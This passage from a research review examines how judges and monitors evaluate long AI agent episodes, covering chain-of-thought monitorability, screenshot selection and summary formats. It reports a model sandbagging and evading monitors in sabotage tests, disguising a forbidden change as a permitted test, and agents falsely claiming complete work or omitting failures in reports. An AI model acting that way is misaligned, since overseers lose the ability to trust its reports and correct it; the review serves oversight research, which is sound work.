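The effect of reasoning also depends on the judge. Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, showed judge models a question and an answer, with or without the reasoning behind the answer. These were factual and mathematical questions rather than agent tasks, so the judges had no screenshots or logs to check. Here are results for 500 factual questions that Qwen3-8B answered, getting 23% right (in percent, without and then with the reasoning):

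| Judge model | Accuracy | False acceptance | False rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 58 → 33 | 50 → 86 | 16 → 4 |
| GPT-4o | 74 → 74 | 30 → 29 | 11 → 17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 63 → 76 | 45 → 23 | 9 → 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76 → 84 | 29 → 8 | 9 → 44 |

The error rates are calculated from the published shares of all answers. Qwen3-8B accepted most wrong answers once it saw the reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.5 became more accurate overall, mainly because it rejected more answers and most answers were wrong, but its balanced accuracy fell from 81% to 74%. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 improved in both overall accuracy and balanced accuracy, which rose from 73% to 76%.

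A test set with mostly correct answers can also mislead an experimenter. On school mathematics problems where 94% of the answers were correct, showing the reasoning led Qwen3-8B to accept 99% of all answers. Its accuracy rose from 75% to 95%, even though it rejected almost nothing.

A strong judge may not be enough if the model being judged is also strong. When DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the answers and reasoning, all the judges became more likely to accept wrong answers.

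### Monitors that look for misconduct

Reasoning has looked more useful in tests of monitors. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) tests monitorability, a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about an agent's behavior, such as whether the agent used a hint or cheated on a coding task. The paper uses 13 evaluations covering 24 environments. In almost every setting, monitors that read the reasoning did substantially better than monitors that saw only actions and final outputs.

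Many of these properties are hard to see from outside. In one type of test, researchers change the model's environment, for example by adding a hint, and the monitor has to work out why the model's behavior changed. A correct answer may look the same whether or not the model used the hint.

*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) found a similar gap in small models that run their input through the same layers several times. In some examples, the model's reasoning linked its answer to a planted cue, but the final answer didn't mention the link. The researchers chose these examples to illustrate the gap, so the examples don't show how common it is.

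Reasoning and final messages may differ in how much they reveal. OpenAI asked models follow-up questions such as "Did you do something sketchy?" and found that monitors benefited more when they could read the reasoning behind the reply than when they saw only the reply. These results are preliminary, and OpenAI cautions that its evaluations may be unrealistic and that models may recognize them as tests. The results are still a good reason to test reasoning and final messages as separate views.

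### Lower monitorability in GPT-6 Astra

In March 2026, OpenAI described models' reasoning as generally easy to monitor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra in September, reports that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. In adversarial tests, it could deliberately underperform without being caught, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors during sabotage tasks.

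These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring. OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions overall, and saw no evidence that Astra could hide its reasoning inside unrelated text. OpenAI concludes that the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

Monitorability also fell without instructions to evade. The commentary *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's report that it decreased in standard evaluations, which include tests that don't try to change what the model reveals. In one test in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), just telling Astra about a monitor reduced how often a monitor that saw only its reasoning caught it. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI's finding that monitorability was also lower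 at most output lengths when the monitor saw the full context.

*Astra is hard to monitor* also argues that the risk extends beyond tasks needing little reasoning. A model might use its reasoning to work out harmless-looking parts of a harmful plan, just as someone planning a revolution could use a notebook for train times without mentioning the revolution.

In Astra's sabotage tests, monitors that saw actions did much better than monitors that saw only reasoning. This seems to reverse the 2025 result, probably because sabotage leaves traces in tool calls, while using a hint may leave none. Monitors that see both can still make mistakes. In one case, Astra described a forbidden change as a permitted test, and the monitor did not rate it suspicious enough to flag.

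Overseers may see even less of future models' reasoning. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts worried that Astra's looped design would encourage other companies to build models whose reasoning people can't read at all.

Overseers outside the company may also receive only summaries of the reasoning. When the UK's AI Security Institute tested Astra, up to 80% of these summaries were missing from long simulated cyber episodes. An experimenter should treat raw and summarized reasoning as different views and report how often each is missing.

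### Matching testimony to the question

Much of the disagreement between these studies arises because their overseers had to answer different questions. When overseers judge whether the task succeeded, the deciding evidence is usually in the environment, and the agent's reasoning and claims are most useful for showing where to look. The agent's reasoning may be the best evidence available when they judge what it was trying to do.

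An incriminating statement should usually count for more than a reassuring one. Suppose agents cheat in 10% of test episodes, and a monitor finds incriminating reasoning in 80% of the episodes with cheating and 2% of the others. If it finds none in an episode, the chance of cheating falls from 10% to about 2%. Now suppose it finds such reasoning in only 20% of a newer model's episodes with cheating, and the other rates stay the same. Finding none would then lower the chance only to about 8%, but finding some would still raise it to about 53%.

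### Judging the evidence before reading the reasoning

A two-pass procedure could keep the useful parts of the reasoning while limiting its influence on the verdict:

1. Show the overseer the task, actions and observations without the agent's reasoning or final message. If the task was to give an answer, include the answer but leave out any claims about how the agent found it.
2. Record a verdict, a confidence rating and any steps that the overseer can't explain.
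3. Reveal the reasoning and the remaining messages.
4. Ask for a second verdict, and require the overseer to point to evidence for any change from failure to success.
5. Record separately what the agent seems to have intended.

In the calendar example, an overseer who notices that the agent selected "All events" would reject the episode in the first pass. Reading why the agent chose it could then show the overseer what went wrong without changing the verdict. In another episode, the reasoning might mention a confirmation page that the overseer had overlooked, which would be a good reason to change a rejection to an acceptance.

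Neither *Gaming the Judge* nor Rosset and colleagues' study shows whether reaching a first verdict from the evidence protects an overseer from the agent's misleading reasoning or claims. *Gaming the Judge* did not test this procedure, because its judgments with and without the agent's reasoning were separate. Rosset and colleagues used a two-stage procedure, but it revealed an automated verifier's reasoning, not the agent's.

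An experiment could compare one-pass and two-pass judgments of the same episodes, with both original and falsified reasoning. The two-pass procedure is worthwhile only if it reduces false acceptance when the reasoning is false without losing much recall when it is honest. A comparison group should judge twice without getting new material. The experiment should also report the first verdicts separately, because some agent products already withhold the agent's text from an automatic checker, which is equivalent to stopping after the first pass.

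## Choosing which steps of a long episode to keep

A long episode may contain more material than an overseer can use, whatever its format. Xue, Qi and colleagues found in *An Illusion of Progress?* (2025) that OpenAI's browser agent Operator often produced more than 100 screenshots in one task. A judge model can take only a limited amount of input in one request (its context limit), and longer inputs cost more. Accuracy may also fall as the input grows, because the step that decides the verdict is harder to find among hundreds of others.

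Cutting isn't always necessary. The judge that Wang and colleagues used recognized completed subgoals well from whole episodes, some with hundreds of steps.

### Separating length from difficulty

*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) cites an analysis of three judges on Lù and colleagues' benchmark. The judges wrongly rejected 12–16% of the successes among the shortest third of episodes and 52–82% among the longest third. Ameur and colleagues did not rerun the analysis, and they caution that it doesn't show that length alone caused the increase.

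The step limit may be part of the explanation. The three published rates for the longest group all fit a total of 44 successes, the same number Rosset and colleagues counted among the runs that went over the limit. If these are the same episodes, the agent had done the task but hit the limit before declaring it finished. The judges may have rejected these runs because they looked unfinished, not because they were long.

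In *WorldBench* (2026), longer runs also generally failed more often. For three of the six agents that Xue and colleagues tested, failed runs took nearly twice as many steps as successful ones.

If long episodes succeed less often than short ones, a judge's overall accuracy can fall with length even when its error rates stay the same. Suppose a judge accepts 40% of failures and rejects 10% of successes at every length. If 80% of short episodes succeed, it judges about 84% of them correctly. If only 20% of long episodes succeed, it judges about 66% of them correctly. Experimenters should therefore report false acceptance and false rejection rates separately for each range of lengths.

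The same caution applies to two other results. In *AgentProcessBench* (2026), judge models were 4 to 13 points less accurate on individual steps in the longest quarter of episodes, and 11 to 22 points less accurate at finding the first error. Part of the second drop is unavoidable, because a longer episode has more steps to choose from. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026) had judges pick the better of two trajectories. Their accuracy was fairly stable below 4,000 tokens but dropped sharply above 32,000, where several scored below chance. Random guessing would score about 50%, so something in the long records probably misled these judges, possibly because judges often failed to penalize a safety violation that came after many harmless turns.

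A better-controlled test varies the amount of material while keeping the episodes the same. *BrowserArena* (2025) asked GPT-4o which of two agents had done better. GPT-4o agreed with people 79% of the time when it read only the text record, and 68% when it also saw animated recordings of the agents' screens. The test covered only 25 tasks, so the gap is about three tasks, and the recordings changed the format of the material as well as the amount.

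Another approach is to add steps that don't matter, as *BabelJudge* (2026) does to measure whether judges prefer longer records. *The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) added turns around the same deciding fact and found that two of seven monitors were near perfect on short transcripts and close to chance on long ones. An experimenter can check any judge for this problem by inserting harmless steps into short episodes and seeing whether its verdicts change.

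### What even sampling loses

The simplest way to shorten an episode is to keep screenshots at regular intervals. If we keep 48 of 300, we keep one in every 6.25. A fact visible in only one screenshot then has a 16% chance of being kept. A fact visible in five consecutive screenshots has an 80% chance, and one visible in seven is always kept.

Suppose the calendar task is part of a 300-step errand, and the dialog with "All events" selected appears in only one screenshot. The overseer has an 84% chance of never seeing it. If a verdict depends on two screenshots, such as two pages with prices to compare, the overseer sees both only about 2.5% of the time on average.

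Choosing the 48 screenshots at random would miss more of the facts that stay on screen across several screenshots. A fact visible in five consecutive screenshots would appear in the selection 58% of the time instead of 80%, because random choices leave larger gaps.

There is little direct evidence on how much such sampling reduces accuracy. The baseline in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* samples screenshots evenly, but very few episodes were long enough for it to drop any.

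Cutting can still help if the overseer makes better use of what remains. Let r be the chance that the cut view keeps the deciding screenshot, a the chance that the overseer rejects the failure when the view includes it, and b the chance when it doesn't. The overseer then catches a share

r × a + (1 − r) × b

of the failures. Suppose a is 90%, b is 20%, and the overseer would catch 70% with the full episode. Cutting catches more failures only if r is above (0.7 − 0.2) / (0.9 − 0.2), or about 71%. Even sampling, with r at 16%, would catch only 31%. A useful filter therefore has to recognize which screenshots matter.

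### WebJudge: choosing screenshots by relevance

Xue and colleagues designed WebJudge to do this in three steps:

1. *Extract the requirements.* A model reads the task and lists its key points, without adding any that the task doesn't state. If the task is to find used cars from 2004 to 2012 and sort them by highest price, the key points include the years and the sort order.
2. *Score the screenshots.* The model describes each screenshot and rates from 1 to 5 how far it shows steps or evidence needed to complete the task. WebJudge keeps those that score 3 or more.
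3. *Judge the episode.* The model receives the task, the key points, the selected screenshots and the full action log, and decides whether the agent succeeded.

The researchers ran six agents on the 300 tasks of Online-Mind2Web, their benchmark of live websites. At least two annotators labelled each run, and a third settled disagreements. The table shows the percentage of runs on which each of three judges agreed with the annotators. The averages leave out the agent SeeAct because it gives no final answer for the WebVoyager judge to read.

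| Judge and screenshots | GPT-4o, average of five agents | GPT-4o, Operator only | o4-mini, average of five agents | o4-mini, Operator only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous Evaluation: last one | 78.4 | 71.7 | 79.5 | 73.3 |
| WebVoyager: all | 73.9 | 76.7 | 78.7 | 78.3 |
| WebJudge: selected ones | 82.9 | 81.8 | 85.7 | 83.7 |

WebJudge agreed with the annotators most often in every column. The last-screenshot judge did better than the all-screenshot judge on average, but worse on Operator, whose episodes tend to be long. As Operator's episodes got longer, both of these judges agreed with the annotators significantly less often, while WebJudge's agreement stayed relatively high even at 80 steps. Some of the decline may come from long episodes failing more often.

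The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of choosing screenshots. Unlike WebJudge, the WebVoyager judge reads the agent's final answer, and Xue and colleagues attribute its low agreement mainly to false claims in those answers. WebJudge's prompt also contains strict rules suited to these tasks, such as requiring a price filter to match the requested range exactly.

One test in the paper changes only the model that selects screenshots for WebJudge. The researchers trained a small model, WebJudge-7B, to score screenshots and left the other two steps to o4-mini. On the three agents whose runs they had kept out of the training data, average agreement rose from 84.1% to 86.0%, or about 17 more episodes out of 900. Better selection therefore seems to help a little, but the test doesn't show how much WebJudge gains from selecting screenshots at all. An ablation, which removes one part of a system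 to see what it contributes, would help answer that, but the paper doesn't report one for WebJudge's three steps.

On Lù and colleagues' benchmark, WebJudge with GPT-4o had a precision of 73.7%, compared with 69.8% for the original study's best judge, which used the same version of GPT-4o. With o4-mini, WebJudge's precision rose to 82.0%, but its recall was only 47.8%, so it rejected more than half of the successful episodes.

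Later versions agree with people about as often. *StructAgent* (2026) used a similar judge built on Qwen3.5-27B, which matched human labels on 129 of 150 examples (86%). *WebRetriever* (2026) reports 97.0% agreement for its own evaluator on three of the Online-Mind2Web agents, compared with 85–87% for WebJudge. That evaluator also uses the requests the browser sent to websites. But it ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a newer model than those WebJudge used, so the extra evidence may not explain the whole difference.

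### The Universal Verifier: a selection for each requirement

WebJudge gives each screenshot a single score. The verifier that Rosset and colleagues built, which they call the Universal Verifier, instead scores each screenshot against every item in a rubric, a list of criteria worth points. In outline, it works like this:

1. A model writes the rubric from the task alone, so that the agent's behavior can't influence the criteria.
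2. A model rates how relevant each screenshot is to each criterion. With M screenshots and N criteria, this produces an M × N grid of ratings.
3. For each criterion, the verifier keeps the few screenshots with the highest ratings. Ties go to the later screenshot, which is more likely to show the current state.
4. A model extracts evidence from the selected screenshots and scores the rubric. If a screenshot contradicts the agent's claims, the screenshot takes precedence.
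5. A separate pass looks for side effects, and the verifier then decides whether the agent achieved the user's goal.

Each criterion gets its own screenshots, so a requirement that filled dozens of pages can't crowd out one that appeared briefly. Extracting the evidence before judging may also help with short episodes, since in *EVIDENT* (2026) it improved a judge's agreement with people in every length group.

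Selection makes each request shorter, but a model still has to process every screenshot. For a typical episode with 47 screenshots and three criteria, the verifier made 65 model calls, 47 of them to rate screenshots. A smaller, cheaper model can do the rating, and the calls can run in parallel.

Rosset and colleagues tested the verifier on CUAVerifierBench, which contains 140 episodes labelled by their own experts and 106 Online-Mind2Web episodes labelled by outside annotators. On the Online-Mind2Web episodes, the verifier agreed with the outcome labels at a kappa of 0.58, while the annotators agreed with each other at 0.53 to 0.57. The researchers conclude that the verifier agrees with people about as often as people agree with each other.

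That conclusion is too favorable, because the 0.58 is based on labels the annotators gave after seeing the verifier's output. Against their first labels, the verifier's kappa was only 0.39, and it rejected 62% of the episodes they had labelled successful. Some of those rejections were probably correct, but the test can't show how many.

### Does the gain come from the design or the model?

The Universal Verifier normally runs on GPT-5.2, a stronger model than the ones the older judges originally used. To separate the two effects, Rosset and colleagues put GPT-5.2 into the older judges and tried other models in their own design. These are the outcome results on the 140 episodes:

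| Model | Design | Kappa | False acceptance | False rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | WebVoyager | 0.31 | 45% | 24% |
| GPT-4o | Universal Verifier | 0.53 | 36% | 12% |
| o4-mini | WebJudge | 0.44 | 22% | 33% |
| o4-mini | Universal Verifier | 0.59 | 15% | 25% |
| GPT-5.2 | WebVoyager | 0.43 | 10% | 44% |
| GPT-5.2 | WebJudge | 0.33 | 7% | 57% |
| GPT-5.2 | Universal Verifier | 0.64 | 1% | 32% |

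With each model, the Universal Verifier made both errors less often than the older designs, so the design matters. But its very low false acceptance rate also depends on the model, since it accepted 36% of failures with GPT-4o. The researchers used these 140 episodes while developing the verifier, which may have improved its scores on them.

The table doesn't show how much of the gain comes from selecting screenshots, because the designs also differ in their rubrics, their prompts and whether they use the agent's final answer. Rosset and colleagues estimate informally that good rubric design produced about half of the improvement in kappa during development. To measure the effect of selection, an experimenter would have to keep the rubric and prompts fixed and compare the selected screenshots with an evenly spaced set of the same size.

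### Steps that the instruction doesn't mention

Both filters start from the user's instruction, so they may drop the screenshots that show the agent doing something the user didn't ask for. In one of Rosset and colleagues' examples, a user wanted to compare shipping options for a car part, and the agent also added the part to the cart. A screenshot of the cart doesn't help show that the comparison is complete, so a filter could easily give it a low score.

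In the calendar example, either filter would probably keep the dialog, because it concerns the deletion the user requested. But if the agent had also accepted an invitation to another meeting, the screen showing the invitation would match none of the requirements. WebJudge's full action log might still reveal the acceptance if it includes the button's name, but not if it gives only the click's coordinates.

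The Universal Verifier's separate pass for side effects is meant to solve this problem. The pass is a single request made after the steps are selected, so it presumably relies on the action log and the evidence already extracted. Even showing a judge the right step may not be enough. *AgentHorizon* (2026), a study of judges on long computer tasks, warns that a judge may confirm that the requested output exists but overlook an action that makes the episode unacceptable.

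Nobody seems to have measured how often these filters hide a side effect. The Universal Verifier found between 0.2 and 2 side-effect errors per 100 episodes, depending on the agent and benchmark, but this count excludes any it missed. Its own benchmark of 140 episodes is also too small to settle the question, since at a rate of one per 100 it would contain only one or two side effects.

An experimenter could test a filter on about 100 episodes with known side effects. They would mark the screenshots that show each side effect, count how often the filter keeps at least one of them, and compare the judge's verdicts before and after restoring the missing screenshots. In the meantime, a sensible precaution is to keep the screenshots before and after any action that buys, sends, deletes or submits something, even if their relevance scores are low.

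## Replacing the record with a summary or an index

WebJudge and the Universal Verifier both pass some of the original screenshots to the judge. We can shorten an episode much further by replacing the record with text about it, such as a free-form summary, a list of facts extracted from each screen, or an index that links to places in the record.

In a free summary, the writer decides what matters and puts it in prose. An extraction lists what each screen or command output contained, with no judgment of whether the agent succeeded. An index divides the episode into events or activities and gives the location of each. The table shows all three for the calendar example.

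| Replacement | Example | What can be lost | What can be invented | Can the overseer check it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free summary | "The agent opened the meeting and deleted it." | Anything the writer overlooked or thought unimportant | Actions, results and reasons | Only by going back to the full record |
| Extracted facts | "Screen 3: dialog 'Delete recurring event', 'All events' selected" | Details that the extractor did not put into words | Misread text, or a wrong description of an image | Yes, if each fact names its screenshot and the overseer can open it |
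| Linked index | "Step 3: chose an option in a dialog (screenshot 3)" | Events without an entry, and details behind a vague label | Labels, if a model writes them | Yes, for the events that have entries |

Omissions from a summary are harder to catch than false statements. An overseer can check a false statement against the record, but nothing in the summary indicates which events it leaves out.

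### Agents' summaries of their own work

The most common ready-made summary is the report an agent writes when it finishes. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 435 reports from real coding sessions with the records of the work and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of the reports (37%). In one case the paper describes, an agent added code to create missing database tables and reported that the tables would now exist when the program needed them. But the code discarded every command it was supposed to run, and the user found out when the same errors came back.

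Those figures count false and unsupported claims, not failures that a report leaves out. Few studies seem to have counted omissions. The most direct test is in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked agents built on 12 models to review every file in a collection, such as the code of a billing service, and to explain how they had scoped the review. They then used the tool records to check which files each agent had read. A file counted as read if the records contained even one line found only in that file.

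Agents missed at least one file in 774 of 1,140 runs. They disclosed the gap in 152 of those runs, did not mention it in 213, and falsely claimed a complete review in 409.

Grok-4.6's incomplete reviews were misleading more often than Claude Opus 5's (76% compared with 59%), but counting only false claims would suggest the opposite. Grok-4.6 falsely claimed to have read everything in 10% of its incomplete reviews, compared with 59% for Claude Opus 5. In another 66%, Grok-4.6 omitted the fact that it hadn't read everything, which Claude Opus 5 never did.

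The researchers had planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed those defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had read something from every file.

Agents' admissions of incomplete work or failure seem more reliable than their claims of success. *AgentSWE* (2026), which tests coding agents on building other agents, found nine final reports that the records contradicted, and in all nine the agent had claimed completion. The records contradicted none of the 21 reports in which agents admitted partial completion or failure. In the same study, DeepSeek-V4-Flash left out four drops in performance that were listed in its own development record.

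Progress notes written during a task can also be incomplete. In one setup in *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026), the software stopped a session if the agent didn't write a required progress marker. Missing markers ended 22.7% of sessions, while premature claims of completion ended 1.6%. The paper concludes that progress reports are useful for diagnosis, but that software shouldn't rely on them alone when it can work out the same information from trusted records.

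Comparing a report with the agent's trajectory can catch false claims. Yang and colleagues built a detector that checks each claim separately, guided by a list of common reporting errors. It achieved a macro-F1 of 93% on 419 reports, about 13 points higher than GPT-6 Astra achieved when given a one-line request to find unfaithful claims. Both had the trajectory, so the improvement came from how the detector used it. However, a report could pass this check and still omit a serious failure.

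None of these studies seems to have compared the verdicts overseers reach from a summary with those they reach from the full record of the same episodes. The judge that read descriptions of page changes in Lù and colleagues' study had weak precision, but its prompt also differed from the other judges' prompts. A direct test would use episodes with known failures and have both the agent and a separate model summarize each one. The experimenter would count how many summaries mention the deciding fact, then compare the verdicts from each summary with those from the record.

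### Extracting facts before judging

*EVIDENT* provides better evidence about extraction. It tests web agents on 220 tasks on live English and Korean websites, and its judge works in three steps:

1. A model transcribes the text in each screenshot and notes visual details such as icons, selected options and the contents of photos. Its instructions forbid it to judge success or look at the agent's answer.
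2. The judge model splits the answer into claims. It matches these claims, and a human-written list of facts the agent needed to check, to the extracted entries.
3. The judge decides whether the matched entries support the claims and show the required facts.

The researchers compared this method with three that gave the judge screenshots directly. They kept the judge model (Qwen3-VL-235B) and the episodes the same, and measured agreement with human labels (in percent):

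| What the judge received | 1–17 steps | 18–34 steps | 35–50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracted evidence | 89 | 97 | 89 |
| All screenshots, at reduced resolution | 72 | 64 | 68 |
| Groups of eight screenshots, with prior text recognition | 70 | 58 | 58 |
| Groups of eight screenshots only | 63 | 58 | 58 |

The human labels cover 126 episodes. If the three length groups are about the same size, a single episode changes a group's score by more than two points, so the small differences between lengths mean little. The gap of at least 17 points between extraction and the other methods is much harder to attribute to chance.

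The other three methods never gave the judge all the original screenshots at full resolution in one request. Shrinking the images can remove details, and splitting them into groups makes it harder to connect distant steps. Extraction may therefore have helped both by keeping evidence that the other methods lost and by making the evidence easier to use. The experiment doesn't separate these effects.

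Extraction also caused some errors. In one episode, a product photo supported the agent's description of a table with a round top and slim legs, but the extracted text left those details out. All three judge models failed to recognize that the agent had succeeded. The main judge agreed with people on 86% of the tasks that depended on visual cues, compared with 93–95% of other tasks.

The extractor can also introduce invented details, because it is allowed to write the most plausible reading of a hard-to-read Korean product name if it notes the uncertainty. The final step receives only the entries that the second step matched as support, so an entry that contradicts the answer could be left out before the verdict.

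### Success with and without evidence

*EVIDENT* reports three success rates, each stricter than the one before:

- *Task success rate*: the share of episodes in which the answer appears to complete the task.
- *Evidence success rate*: the share in which the agent also saw the evidence it needed.
- *Grounded success rate*: the share in which that evidence also supports the main claims in the answer.

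These are the results for the three commercial agents (in percent):

| Agent | Language | Task success | Evidence success | Grounded success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | English | 87.1 | 70.0 | 55.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Korean | 81.3 | 70.7 | 45.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | English | 80.0 | 57.1 | 35.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Korean | 74.0 | 42.0 | 30.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | English | 70.0 | 61.4 | 51.4 |
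| GPT-5.4 | Korean | 56.7 | 44.0 | 27.3 |

Requiring the agent to have seen the evidence lowers success by 9 to 32 points, and requiring support for its claims lowers it by another 10 to 25. The stricter measures also change the ranking. In English, Claude Opus 4.7 is ahead of GPT-5.4 on task success but behind it on grounded success.

In one episode, a user with no technical background wanted a beginner's certificate in data analytics. The agent never left the course website's front page, which showed only a card with the name of a certificate. It still recommended that certificate and described its curriculum and suitability for beginners. The recommendation was good, so an overseer who saw only the answer would probably accept it. Whether the episode is a failure depends on whether the task required the agent to check.

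Three annotators reviewed all 27 Gemini episodes in which the judge had flagged a plausible answer as lacking the necessary evidence. All three agreed with the judge on 25. They didn't review a matching set of episodes the judge had passed, so this test doesn't show how many such cases the judge missed.

### An index of an agent's decisions

Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, tested a linked index on AgentMonBench, their benchmark for monitors of software work. The monitors had to find decisions that a user would want to check. The benchmark has three subsets of 100 examples each:

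- *SpecGAP*: The researchers removed requirements from a task document. The monitor has to find behavior in the code that the document no longer specifies.
- *SilentSwap*: The researchers changed five behaviors in a program without making its existing tests fail. The monitor has to find where the code no longer matches the document.
- *FeedbackTrace*: The monitor reads a real session with a coding agent up to the moment when the user objected. It has to identify the decision behind the objection.

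Only FeedbackTrace uses records of agent episodes. In the other two subsets, the monitor inspects a program and its task document.

The index is called an Evidence-Grounded Behavior Graph. A program splits the material into pieces, records where each came from, and groups the pieces that belong to one activity. In a session, an activity consists of the user's request, the agent's action and the response. The program then groups activities by task and links related groups. It doesn't use a language model, so it shouldn't add events that didn't happen, but it leaves out some material, including user messages that it can't connect to any activity.

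The table compares all eight monitors' scores with direct access to the original material and with the graph, on scales from 0 to 100. The first score measures how well a monitor located the changed code. The second measures how closely its description matched the decision the user objected to, and the third is the share of sessions in which it cited at least one correct piece of evidence.

| Monitor | SilentSwap: location | FeedbackTrace: decision | FeedbackTrace: evidence |
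|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 40.3 → 45.5 | 46.0 → 48.5 | 53 → 57 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 41.7 → 62.3 | 51.3 → 50.8 | 54 → 58 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 46.4 → 67.1 | 48.0 → 49.3 | 55 → 61 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 29.4 → 42.5 | 37.8 → 48.0 | 48 → 60 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 26.2 → 49.2 | 41.5 → 48.0 | 54 → 60 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 28.8 → 40.8 | 25.8 → 28.0 | 34 → 37 |
| Kimi K3 | 55.5 → 68.1 | 42.0 → 50.5 | 55 → 61 |
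| GLM-5.3 | 56.0 → 70.8 | 44.3 → 51.8 | 51 → 57 |

The graph helped every monitor find evidence, but the gains on FeedbackTrace were only 3 to 12 sessions out of 100. Finding the right place also didn't always help a monitor understand it. With the graph, GPT-5.6 Terra described users' objections slightly less well, GPT-5.6 Sol explained the changes in SilentSwap no better, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash was slightly worse at identifying the missing requirements in SpecGAP.

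The design of the index also matters. Seven of the eight monitors were worse at identifying missing requirements with RepoGraph, which links code by its structure, than with direct access. On FeedbackTrace, when the behavior graph kept its task groups and links but listed the pieces of each activity separately, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 cited correct evidence less often than with the original record.

Every example in these tests contained something to find, so the researchers also ran three monitors on a second set in which half the examples contained nothing worth raising. On FeedbackTrace, the graph raised the share of real problems that GLM-5.3 flagged from 46% to 54% and lowered its false alarm rate from 36% to 16%. Even with the graph, GPT-5.6 Luna flagged 94% of the sessions with a problem and 84% of those without one, so it could barely tell them apart.

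### How often monitors had the evidence and missed it

Sun and colleagues also checked whether the deciding evidence was in view when three of the monitors failed with the graph. This comes close to measuring the shares of missing and unused evidence:

| Subset | Monitor | Failures | Evidence missing | Evidence in view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpecGAP | GPT-5.6 Luna | 362 of 484 | 19% | 81% |
| SpecGAP | Kimi K3 | 258 of 484 | 24% | 76% |
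| SpecGAP | GLM-5.3 | 273 of 484 | 26% | 74% |
| SilentSwap | GPT-5.6 Luna | 221 of 500 | 23% | 77% |
| SilentSwap | Kimi K3 | 139 of 500 | 27% | 73% |
| SilentSwap | GLM-5.3 | 111 of 500 | 31% | 69% |
| FeedbackTrace | All three | 55–59 of 100 | 0% | 100% |

For example, GPT-5.6 Luna failed to locate 221 of the 500 changes in SilentSwap. In 19 cases it had not opened the right file, and in 32 the view left out the relevant passage. In the other 170, the view included the evidence. Supplying all the missing code could therefore have prevented at most 51 of the 221 failures.

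The table uses GLM-5.2's scoring of the monitors' answers. When Qwen3.7-Max scored them instead, the evidence was in view for 72–81% of failures in the first two subsets and again for all failures in FeedbackTrace.

A larger share of failures caused by missing evidence doesn't mean that a view is worse. GLM-5.3 had the largest share on SilentSwap because it made better use of the evidence it had. It failed 34 times for lack of evidence, compared with 51 for GPT-5.6 Luna.

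"In view" means only that the evidence appeared somewhere in the monitor's input. It may have been hard to spot, so a clearer layout might still prevent some of these failures. The researchers checked only runs that used the graph, so their figures don't show how the shares would differ with direct access to the original material.

### Timelines that link to the transcript

*Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool from the UK's AI Security Institute and Meridian Labs for reviewing very long runs. The tool puts recorded events, such as messages from the human operator, on the same timeline as activity labels written by a judge model. A reviewer can trace each event or label back to its place in the transcript.

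The researchers tried the tool on a run in which a Claude Opus 4.7 agent wrote a machine-learning paper. The agent delegated work to other agents 79 times, and the run produced about 13 million tokens. The judge model labelled only 2 of the main agent's 580 outputs "Hypothesising". The agent may have formed few hypotheses, or some may have gone unlabelled because each output could have only one label. The researchers therefore treat a missing label as weak evidence that something didn't happen.

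The judge model labelled each output five times and gave the same label all five times for 82% of them. This shows only that the labels are fairly repeatable. The researchers say they would need independent expert labels to establish whether the model's labels are correct.

Some entries also reveal less than they seem to. The label for a delegated task describes what the main agent asked for, which may differ from what the other agent did. An entry showing that one agent opened another's file doesn't show that the first agent used the contents. The paper doesn't test whether reviewers reach more accurate verdicts with the timeline than with the transcript or an ordinary summary.

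### Why compression can cause or prevent missed failures

Shortening a record, like dropping screenshots, can remove the deciding fact or make it easier to find, so the same calculation applies. A summary that omits the deciding fact and describes the task as successful may also make the overseer less likely to reject the episode than if they had seen nothing.

Suppose an overseer catches 60% of failures with the full record, and 90% when a shorter view includes the deciding fact. An extraction includes that fact for 85% of failures, and the overseer catches 20% of the rest. A free summary includes it for only 50%, and its reassuring wording means that the overseer catches just 5% of the rest. The overseer then catches

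extraction: 0.85 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.20 = 79.5%

free summary: 0.50 × 0.90 + 0.50 × 0.05 = 47.5%

Compared with the full record, the extraction prevents missed failures and the summary causes more of them.

The chance that the text keeps the deciding fact also depends on whether the agent or another model writes it. If the calendar agent never detected that it had selected "All events", it couldn't report the mistake, but another model working from the screenshots might detect it. The chance may also differ between kinds of failure, since an extraction that preserves prices well may lose what a photo shows, so experimenters should measure it separately for each kind.

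For long episodes, a reasonable choice is an index that software builds from recorded events, with the extracted text and original screenshot attached to each entry. Every deletion, purchase, message and submission should have its own entry, whether or not a model considers it important. The index should mark which labels a model wrote. In the calendar example, the label "chose an option in a dialog" wouldn't reveal the mistake, but the attached text would show that the option was "All events". The overseer could open the screenshot to confirm it.

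## Letting the overseer search the record or query the environment

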